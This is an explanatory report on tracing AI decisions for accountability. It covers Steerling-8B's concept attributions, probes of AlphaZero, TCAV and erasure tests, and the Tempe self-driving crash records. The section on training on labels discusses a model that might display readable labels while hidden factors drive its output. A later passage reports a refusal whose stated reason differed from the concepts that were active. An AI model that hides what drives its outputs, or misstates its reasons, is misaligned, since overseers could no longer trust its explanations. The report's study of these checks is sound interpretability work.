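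Suppose the state has two numbers instead of 4,096 and the text reads "The bank refused the loan because of the applicant's", followed by a blank. The weights are (2, 1) for the word "income" and (1, 2) for the word "history". The concept "consumer lending" has direction (1, 1) and score 0.8, so it adds (0.8, 0.8) to the state. This raises the score of "income" by 0.8 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4.

| Part | Adds to the state | "income" | "history" |
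| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Consumer lending" (named) | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| "Formal tone" (named) | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Discovered concept | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Remainder | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Total | (1.5, 1.0) | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The model writes "income". "Consumer lending" supplies 60% of that word's score, but it adds just as much to the score of the runner-up, "history". Without "consumer lending", "income" would still score higher, 1.6 to 1.1, whereas without the discovered concept, "history" would score higher, 4.0 to 3.5. Madsen and colleagues rank concepts by their contribution to the words the model wrote, which would put "consumer lending" first here. An investigator who wants to know why the model chose one word over another should first subtract each concept's contribution to the runner-up from its contribution to the chosen word.

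### Five conditions for trusting an attribution

Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for an attribution like the one in the table above and link each one to a decision they made when building the model.

| Condition | What it requires | Design choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nativeness | The quantity takes part in computing the output | Predictions pass through the sum of concepts |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts what happens when someone changes the quantity | The output scores are a plain sum of contributions |
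| Validity | The model has met such changes in training | Training on text with blanks |
| Interpretation | The name accurately describes what the quantity encodes | Labelled passages, and a penalty for wrong concept scores |
| Coverage | The concepts account for a minimum share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Penalties that keep the remainder small |

The conditions are useful because they can fail separately. Leakage, for example, breaks only the interpretation condition, since a tester can still predict the exact effect of changing a leaky score.

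Changes to concepts were not valid at first. When the team added a concept's direction to the model's internal state to steer it towards that concept, roughly a third of the less common concepts had no effect, however strongly the team added them. The model's training had included blanks but never added concepts. The team then trained it briefly on such additions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the presence of the requested concept in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, compared with 0.03 when it was not requested, and writing quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Asking for the concept in the prompt had given the earlier version 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality.

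A concept's contribution exactly matches the drop in a word's score only when a tester removes that concept just before the output and changes nothing else. If the removal makes the model produce a different word, everything it writes afterward can change, and the contributions don't predict those changes.

### Tracing to the prompt and to the training data

Guide Labs wants users to be able to trace an output to the prompt and to training data as well as to concepts.

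Steerling uses integrated gradients to score how much each prompt word affects the output. The method changes a word's numbers step by step from those of a blank to those of the actual word, and adds up how much the output score changes along the way. A blank is a sensible starting point because the model saw many missing words in training. A model that writes from left to right usually hasn't, so its response to a missing word may be meaningless. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) applies the same method to a concept's score, which links prompt words to concepts and concepts to output words. However, the four measures of interpretability that Madsen and colleagues publish all concern concepts, so they don't show how well the prompt scores predict the effect of actually blanking out a word.

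The system searches all 11 billion training passages for those most similar to what the model wrote. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026) described this as tracing an output to "specific training documents that shaped it", but Madsen and colleagues claim only that the passages are similar to the output. Showing that a passage caused an output would require estimating what the model would have written without that passage in its training, which they consider infeasible at this scale. Guide Labs' own examples show the difference between similarity and causation. For a story about a mathematician in a town called Mathville, the search returned a blurb for a school mystery and a passage about an old farmer's ducks.

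Even the similarity is measured indirectly. Madsen and colleagues say it should reflect how the model itself represents the text, but the index holds representations from a different model, and a small network translates between the two. In a test with 1,000 passages from the index, the search found the passage itself among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but not that the passages it finds influenced the model's output.

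### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without concepts at four levels of computing power, using both left-to-right models and models like Steerling. The performance gap between versions with and without concepts was small and didn't grow as the models got larger. One reason is that the list of concepts stays the same length, so the parts that handle concepts made up 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling's.

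The largest of these runs used about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times as many, and the team compares it only with other developers' models, so the increase in error from using concepts at that size is an extrapolation. Extrapolating from the smaller models with concepts gave a fairly good estimate of Steerling's error (2.61, against an actual 2.72), but this doesn't show what the error would have been without concepts.

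The table shows average benchmark scores, in per cent. The compute figures are from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of the work. The last column shows scores on a partly different set of tests, for versions that the developers trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Training compute | Base version | Instruction version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
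| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The base version scores about 10% below the average of the other models, which is respectable given the difference in compute. The instruction version, the one people would normally talk to, scores about a quarter below. The other models are also small, date from 2023 to 2025, and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

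LLaDA is the most similar model because it also fills in blanks, and it scores 10 points higher with about twice the compute. At least part of this gap has causes other than the concepts. Steerling's main training included little mathematics and code, and the team traced a fall in its general knowledge to a stretch of training with too many blanks. Later training repaired much of this damage.

### How much of a prediction has a name

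Guide Labs reports in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts. This often-cited figure combines named and discovered concepts. Madsen and colleagues also report only the combined share: 85.1% after the main training, 87.6% after a second stage, and 89.3% after instruction training. The remainder supplied the other 14.9%, 12.4% and 10.7%.

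In the loan example, the same measure gives 80%, made up of 67.5% from named concepts and 12.5% from the discovered one. A model with 5% from named concepts and 75% from discovered ones would also score 80%, but a reader could understand far less of it.

Steerling's discovered concepts appear to matter a lot. Training pushes them to reproduce everything in the internal state that the labels leave out, so a high combined share is expected even if the named concepts contribute little. In an experiment with a smaller model, storing the discovered concepts' directions in full instead of compressed form raised the combined share from about 80% to 90%, without any change to the named concepts.

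Discovered concepts can be named afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) looks at the tokens each one promotes most. Some are easy to interpret, such as one that promotes British spellings and another that promotes the word "you" in six languages. Discovered concepts mostly score 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure of coherence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for named concepts. A name given afterwards is a guess based on a few tokens, whereas a named concept at least had labelled examples.

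The remainder is small, but a model trained without it was less accurate. Ismail and colleagues' 2025 design had no remainder. When the team later trained a smaller model that way, its accuracy on one benchmark, where guessing gives 25%, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the remainder.

### Does training on labels only make a model look readable?

simulus, in *simulus shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, called Steerling an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique". This is a nickname among AI safety writers for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way might learn to display the right labels while something else drives its decisions. simulus was unsure of the training details and asked experts to weigh in.

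Madsen and colleagues don't mention the post, but their conditions can be used to answer it. A detector added to a finished model shows only that some information is present, not that the model uses it. Steerling's concepts lie on the path to the output, so each has a known effect on every word's score. That doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly, so the team also relies on labels, measures against leakage, and tests of the names.

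The first part of this reply, that the contributions add up exactly to the score, is no evidence that the concepts drive the model's output. Steerling calculates the remainder by subtracting the concepts from *h*, then adds the concepts back, so the sum is always *h*. The contributions would add up to the same score even if someone replaced all the concept directions with random ones. Deleting the concept machinery from the finished model wouldn't change its output, unless someone was using the machinery to edit that output.

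Better evidence comes from removing or changing parts of the sum. During training, the team randomly dropped parts of the remainder and often replaced predicted concepts with the labelled ones, which forced the model to use its concepts. Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the named and discovered concepts together carry most of what the model needs. The experiments with added directions show that many named concepts also change the text in the way their names suggest.

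Guide Labs also cut the rate of harmful replies to a set of test prompts from 80% to 29% by editing concepts. The edits included copying the concept scores of the sentence "I cannot help with that", so the result shows that concept scores can force a refusal, but not that the concepts named in a harmful reply caused that reply.

The Mistral judge rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept promotes most, and the average was 3.73 out of 5 after the main training. Nothing in training had directly rewarded that match up to then, so the score is a fairly independent check on the names. The match depends heavily on how the model is trained. In a smaller model, phasing out the labelled values early left general abilities intact, but the score was only about 2.6 instead of 3.7. In Steerling, the team phased them out only in the second stage, and the score rose slightly to 3.77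 and later 3.81.

That change removed one protection against leakage, since the model now generates text entirely from its own concept scores, as in joint training. The main remaining safeguard is a penalty on correlation between the named and discovered parts. Like concept whitening, this penalty misses nonlinear relationships, and it doesn't compare named concepts with each other. The correlation rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training, so the two parts overlap more in the version that answers questions.

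The labels probably describe much of what the named concepts do, but it is still unknown how much of the model's behaviour depends on those concepts. A direct test would be to remove the discovered concepts as well as the remainder and see what the model can still do.

### What an investigator could reconstruct

If a bank used Steerling to draft loan decisions and an applicant later asked why a draft said "refused", the bank would need to have kept the full prompt, the output, the model version, and the order in which the model filled the blanks. The order matters because the model's internal state at each blank depends on which neighbouring blanks were already filled.

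It could also store the internal state for each token. At two bytes per number, that takes about 8 kilobytes per token, or less than 6 megabytes for a 700-token letter. A tester can recompute the concept scores, the remainder and the output scores from the state and the saved weights, without rerunning the 32 layers. Storing only the 160 active concepts would take about a kilobyte per token, but would lose the remainder.

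| Question | What the tester can find out |
| --- | --- |
| Which concepts favoured "refused" over the next-best word, and by how much? | An exact answer |
| Would that word have changed without a particular concept? | An exact answer for the word; for the rest of the letter, the tester must rerun the model |
| Which parts of the application mattered? | An estimate, which the tester can check by blanking them out and rerunning |
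| What does a discovered concept stand for? | A guess from the tokens it promotes |
| Why did the prompt activate these concepts? | The prompt words involved, but not the reasoning in the 32 layers |
| Which training document was responsible? | Only which documents are similar |

Guide Labs calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model". Steerling's weights are public, so an outsider could run these tests too. But Guide Labs did not release the training code, so outsiders can't easily retrain the model to include a term that becomes important only in court.

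Even the exact answers may not tell the applicant why the model refused the application. Most of the named concepts are topics, because the team derived them from what passages are about. "Consumer lending" and "personal bankruptcy" would show what the model was writing about when it produced "refused", but not that it had found the applicant's debts too high or had applied the bank's policy correctly. To find that out, the tester would have to change the debts in the application and run the model again, which is possible with any language model.

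A shorter list of concepts might better explain a single type of decision. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to list concepts for specific classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or sorting news stories by subject. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists well labelled but far too narrow for a general language model. The narrowness helps an investigator, though. A classifier gives one answer instead of hundreds of words, so one set of concept scores covers the whole decision. A bank could build its list from the reasons in its lending policy, but it would still have to check for leakage, and the list would be useless for any other task.

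## AlphaZero's chess: looking for terms the system was never taught

A lawsuit may depend on a term that the bank's list leaves out. To use that term in an explanation, someone has to find it in a network that is already trained. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, is a good test of whether that is possible. It learned only by playing against itself, so nobody taught it "king safety" or "threat". But chess players have had centuries to name what matters on a board, and ordinary software can calculate many of those things exactly.

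AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result. The search uses the network to evaluate sequences of moves, then chooses a move. AlphaZero therefore doesn't always play the move the network rates highest.

### Training a detector afterwards

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network's activations for human chess terms. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a term from the activations at one layer:

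estimate of the term = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

The *a*'s are the activations, and the *w*'s and *b* belong to the probe. Training the probe changes only the *w*'s and *b*, not the network. For a yes-or-no term, a further step turns the total into a probability.

1. The team wrote or borrowed a small program to calculate each term. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a hand-written formula for judging positions, which includes scores for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, space, threats and king safety. The team added 116 terms of its own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.
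2. It drew positions from 100,000 recorded games. Most probes learned from 100,000 positions, and the ones for rare yes-or-no terms from at least 50,363, half of them with the term and half without.
3. It ran the positions through the network and recorded the activations after each of its 20 blocks of layers.
4. It trained a separate probe for every term, every block, and many stages of AlphaZero's own training.
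5. It scored each probe on 30,000 other positions, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The chess labels took almost no effort to produce because a program supplied them. Nobody can write a program like that for bone spurs, so radiologists had to label the knee X-rays.

### What the probes found and missed

Probes found many of the terms in the network. Typically, they scored poorly on the raw position, on the untrained network, and on the network during roughly the first 32,000 of its million training steps, after which scores rose fast. In the trained network, scores rose over roughly the first ten blocks and then levelled off. One exception was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, which became easier to detect all the way through the network.

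Other terms became harder to detect later in training or deeper in the network. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to detect as AlphaZero improved, and then harder. Its score for "imbalance", a correction for particular combinations of pieces, was detectable in early blocks but not in the last one. McGrath and colleagues also used an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the activations without giving it any terms, and most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained. Human terms seem to describe the first half of the network much better than the second.

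Even where a probe works well, its mistakes can show that the network's version of a human term is close to the original but not the same. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off, the researchers found 12 in which it was too favourable to White. In all 12, Black was about to lose its queen in an exchange. Stockfish extends its search during exchanges, so its formula can ignore them. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network probably has to look ahead a little.

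The team also tried to predict the network's forecast of the result from the terms alone. Material and space began to matter after 2,000 training steps, and mobility, threats and king safety only after 8,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, came to a similar view by comparing games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He concluded that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of what pieces are worth, and that the version at 32,000 steps, which won all 100 games between the two, had a solid one.

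Chess may be an unusually favourable case. Koh and colleagues trained probes on ordinary networks for X-ray and bird images and compared them with bottleneck models, which learn the terms from the start.

| Network | X-rays: typical error in the terms | Birds: wrong attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network with probes | 0.68 | 9.3% |
| Bottleneck model (independent training) | 0.53 | 3.4% |

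On birds, the probes made nearly three times as many mistakes as the bottleneck model, although the ordinary network was better at naming the species. The network may not fully compute attributes such as wing colour, or it may compute them in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up, and an investigator can't tell which from an inaccurate probe.

### Thirty pictures of a term

A lawyer with a new term won't have 100,000 labelled examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that can work with far fewer examples and also measures whether the system's output responds to the term.

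1. Collect examples of the term, such as pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction that leads most directly from "random" to "striped" is the concept activation vector, *v*.
4. Take a picture that belongs to the class in question, such as a zebra, and calculate how fast the network's score for "zebra" changes when its activations move slightly along *v*. This is the sensitivity.
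5. Repeat step 4 for every zebra picture. The TCAV score is the share with a positive sensitivity.
6. Repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures. Discard the term if the scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

Suppose a layer of a knee network has two activations and the vector for "cyst" is (0.6, 0.8). For one patient, the referral score rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. The sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, so a slightly stronger cyst signal would raise the score. For another patient, the rates are 1 and −1, and the sensitivity is −0.2. If 80 of 100 referred patients have positive sensitivities, the TCAV score is 0.8.

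That score describes the whole class, and it counts a tiny positive sensitivity the same as a large one. An investigator examining one disputed referral needs the patient's own figure, which is 0.4. Even that figure describes only the effect of a small change in the cyst signal, and doesn't show whether the decision would flip if the signal disappeared.

In one test, 30 image-search pictures per term were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other terms tested when a network recognised dumbbells. In another, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions that were sometimes wrong. Removing the captions showed which networks relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched those results. Fifty people who tried to judge this from saliency maps were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

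The most useful example for accountability is a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. It often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). Without retraining the network, TCAV showed that the network's score for level 1 was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1.

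The examples still have to be chosen carefully, because the vector captures whatever they have in common. When Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes.

### Present is not the same as used

A network can compute something that its later layers don't use. McGrath and colleagues say that methods like theirs show correlation, not causation. Their probes therefore show that "king safety" was available in AlphaZero's activations, but not that AlphaZero chose a move because of it. A probe can mislead in two ways, and researchers have a separate check for each.

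The probe may have learned the term itself instead of finding it in the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this on ELMo, an early language network, with probes that labelled each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned random labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them.

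A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A larger probe, itself a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, respectively. The larger probe could have learned nearly any set of labels, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one.

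*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to the control task's design. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task a poor imitation of language. Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes adapted to rule out a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might have been detecting only how far along a model was in its reasoning text, so the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same point in the text. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

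High selectivity shows that a term is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested for use by erasing terms from the activations of BERT, a language model. They trained a linear probe for a term, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing. Then they had BERT finish its task, which was to identify words, using the altered activations. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

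| Term | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Words right, nothing erased | Term erased | Random directions erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

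Probes detected the start of a phrase well, yet erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six terms in the study, probe accuracy had practically no relation to how much erasing a term hurt performance. Erasing grammatical role did the most damage, but this doesn't show that it was the most important term, because erasing it removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage (last column).

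Erasure also has limits. It removes only what a linear probe can find, and it can remove related terms as well. The network may also have already used the term in an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT does this with phrase boundaries, and erasing the boundaries did lower accuracy by about a point when they hid the word BERT had to predict. Still, erasure is the closest thing to a counterfactual test for an unlisted term. For a disputed referral, the tester would erase "cyst" from the activations for the patient's stored record, run the remaining layers, and see whether the decision changes.

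### Ideas that have no name

All these methods start from a concept that already has a name. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, so some of what it has learned may not have one. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to people.

They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each one they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen and some inferior lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction in the activations, using as few non-zero numbers as possible, whose value was higher at every step of the chosen line than in the inferior ones. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison.)

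Most of these directions were useless, so the team applied two filters. The first kept only teachable ideas, meaning that an early, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on new positions after training on examples of the idea. The team also required that the weaker version rarely chose the right move before training, which alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only new ideas, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the direction better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

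Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each worked through puzzles based on three or four ideas. They attempted a first set unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted a new set based on the same ideas. They received no names or descriptions for the ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
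| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since four people is a very small sample and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have just learned to look for strange moves. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped rule that out, but the researchers ran that comparison only with the AI students.

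One puzzle shows how hard these ideas are to put into words. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues describe the general idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, but say their description may not capture it fully.

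People can sometimes learn an unnamed idea from examples, at least if they are among the best in the world at the subject. That doesn't help a patient or a judge much, because if a medical network relied on such an idea, an expert might learn to predict its decisions and still be unable to say in court what they were based on.

### Descriptions from the network's own activations

Newer methods try to put a network's internal activity into words without a list of terms prepared in advance. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a pair of networks to answer questions about a language model with 8 billion parameters. The encoder reads the model's activations and reduces them to 16 active concepts per token, out of 32,768. The decoder uses only those concepts to answer a question in plain English, such as whether the model assumes that the user is a woman. The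 encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for questions that aren't known in advance.

This comes close to answering in new terms without new examples, which the 2017 proposal said an AI system couldn't do. Huang and colleagues trained the decoder on questions about 78 attributes of users and tested it on two others, gender and age. With enough training, it did about as well as a similar decoder that could read all the activations.

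The concepts behind an answer can be odd, though. In one example where the model took the user to be male, the relevant concepts had automatically generated descriptions that mentioned the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which was in the conversation. In another, a model that refused a harmful request gave the user's safety as its reason, while the decoder's answer was legal liability. Liability concepts were active, which makes the decoder's answer worth investigating, but only a test like erasure could show whether liability affected the refusal.

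In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) take a list of terms from a trained image network. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the image network's activations into a list of numbers, most of them zero, and can approximately reconstruct the activations from that list. Each number is a candidate term. Given ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, GPT-4.1 proposes a name and then labels about 1,000 images. A new bottleneck model learns from those labels.

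The 278 terms for birds cost about $44, or roughly 16 cents each. With about five terms accounting for nearly all of each decision, the new model correctly identified 73.7% of birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network. On skin lesions, the figures were 72.8% and 79.4%. The terms helped explain and correct one mistake, in which the model diagnosed a skin cancer because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that term to zero produced the correct diagnosis.

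De Santis and colleagues warn that a name "is only a hypothesis" about what a number responds to, so they train on fresh labels instead of trusting the numbers. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) add in *Concept Component Analysis* that the theory connecting such numbers with human concepts is still unclear. An investigator also faces the problem Rudin raised, that the new model can give the same answer as the original for a different reason. The method is more useful before a dispute, when a developer can compare the network's own terms with the official list and add any that are missing from it.

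### What to keep, and what a court can do without it

To look for an unlisted term later, a tester needs the activations from the disputed decision or the means to recompute them. One block of AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 numbers per position, or about 33 kilobytes at two bytes each. Saving only the last block's activations could miss a term like "imbalance", which can be detectable in early blocks but not in the last. Keeping the input and the network, and recomputing any layer when somebody asks, usually takes less storage.

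The tester needs the network even if its activations were saved, because training a probe for a new term requires running examples of that term through the same network, and erasure requires the later layers. A retrained network can't replace the original. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, two of the resulting networks gave one well-known reply in the Ruy Lopez opening a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. For AlphaZero, a complete record would also include the search, because the network alone doesn't determine the move.

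Outsiders may not get access even if the owner has kept everything. Neither AlphaZero study released the network, so other researchers can't check the probes or look for a term that the teams left out. In a lawsuit, a court could order the owner to give an expert access, but only to what the owner has kept.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz list the options that remain when the explanation can't be produced. If the network still exists but nobody has examples of the term, the parties can agree on a substitute term, perhaps with a third party's help, or agree to use other evidence, such as statistics on the system's overall results. If the information is missing because one side didn't keep it, American courts can apply remedies they already use in other kinds of dispute. They can draw an inference against the party that could have provided the information, or hold that party liable for unreasonable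 record-keeping.

Because the hospital had deleted the X-ray, a court might assume that the cyst affected the decision not to refer the knee patient. That would decide who pays, but she still wouldn't know the reason for the decision. The assumption would also be harder to justify if the hospital had kept the image and the network, and its experts had looked for the cyst but their probes had failed to find it.

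## The Tempe crash: reconstructing a car's decisions from its records

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Uber had kept detailed records, unlike the hospital that deleted its X-ray, and gave them to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

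The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on data from the car's 39 minutes on public roads that night. The data included what the sensors detected, how the system labelled each object, where it expected the object to go, and what it planned to do in response. The most important sensors were radar, which measures distance with radio waves, and lidar, which uses laser light.

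### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What the system did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | Radar detected her and estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | Treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Started tracking afresh |
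| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No reaction to her |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched between vehicle and other several times | Switched between stationary and along the left lane | Planned to slow down for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Started tracking afresh |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No reaction to her |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Planned to steer around her to the right |
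| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Could no longer steer around her; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | The operator took the wheel, which switched the system off |

The radar first detected Herzberg in plenty of time, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The system could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other, and it gave Herzberg every label except "pedestrian".

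The car's decisions explain only part of why Herzberg died. The operator had been looking down towards her phone from six seconds before the impact until about one second before. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

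### How a new label erased her movement

Each label affected where the system predicted an object would go. The system normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the "goal" of continuing along that lane, then combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its tracking history. Suppose a person's distance from a car's path, measured every half second, is 6.0 metres, then 5.3, then 4.6. The three positions give a speed of 1.4 metres per second, so the person will reach the path in about 3.3 seconds. If the label changes at the third position and the system stops using the first two, it has only one position, 4.6 metres from the path, and no evidence that the person is moving.

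The system repeatedly lost its history of Herzberg's positions. Even when a label lasted long enough for the system to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it gave to vehicles and bicycles. Keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough to correct this prediction.

The design also did not let the system assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. The system could still predict such a crossing from the person's observed speed, but only if it detected them continuously and kept labeling them "pedestrian".

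### The second without braking

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when this delay began. Uber said it had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

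If the danger remained after the delay, the system braked hard only when it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The recorded speeds are enough for a rough counterfactual test of this part of the design. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. With constant deceleration *a* over a distance *d*, a car that starts at speed *v* hits at a speed of

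√(*v*² − 2*ad*)

At 19.3 m/s (43.2 mph) and 7 m/s², this gives about 7.8 m/s, or 17 mph. The table also allows for the time braking would have taken to build up. All the alternatives assume that the brakes respond instantly to commands and that the system brakes even when it can't avoid a collision.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
| --- | --- |
| What happened | 39 mph |
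| No delay, Uber's original limits | 35 mph |
| No delay, with braking allowed to build up four times as fast | 23 mph |
| No delay, 7 m/s² immediately | 17 mph |

Removing the delay alone would have lowered the impact speed by only about 4 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more, and Uber quadrupled that limit after the crash. Local police estimated that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had braked at that rate from the first instant, it would have stopped just short of the pedestrian, but real brakes take a moment to respond.

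### Why the investigators could reconstruct it

Like the values in a concept bottleneck model, the labels were terms people already understood, and they helped determine the car's behaviour. An investigator who sees "other" in the record and knows the rule for it can work out why the system expected Herzberg to stay still. A label added afterwards would not have supported that conclusion.

The times were just as important. A summary such as "the system classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object" would have been true but left out how often the labels changed and how little time the system had left when it predicted a collision.

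The record also kept the system's plans separate from the car's movements. The car slowed from 44.8 to 43.2 mph before the emergency began because, 3.6 seconds before the impact, the system had planned to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. From speed data alone, investigators could have mistaken this for a reaction to Herzberg.

The investigators knew which software version was running, and they could check some of Uber's data against independent records from Volvo's control modules. These modules had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, and their figures for the car's movements agreed with Uber's. The module for Volvo's collision-avoidance systems had no data on those systems, because Uber's design switched them off whenever its own system was driving.

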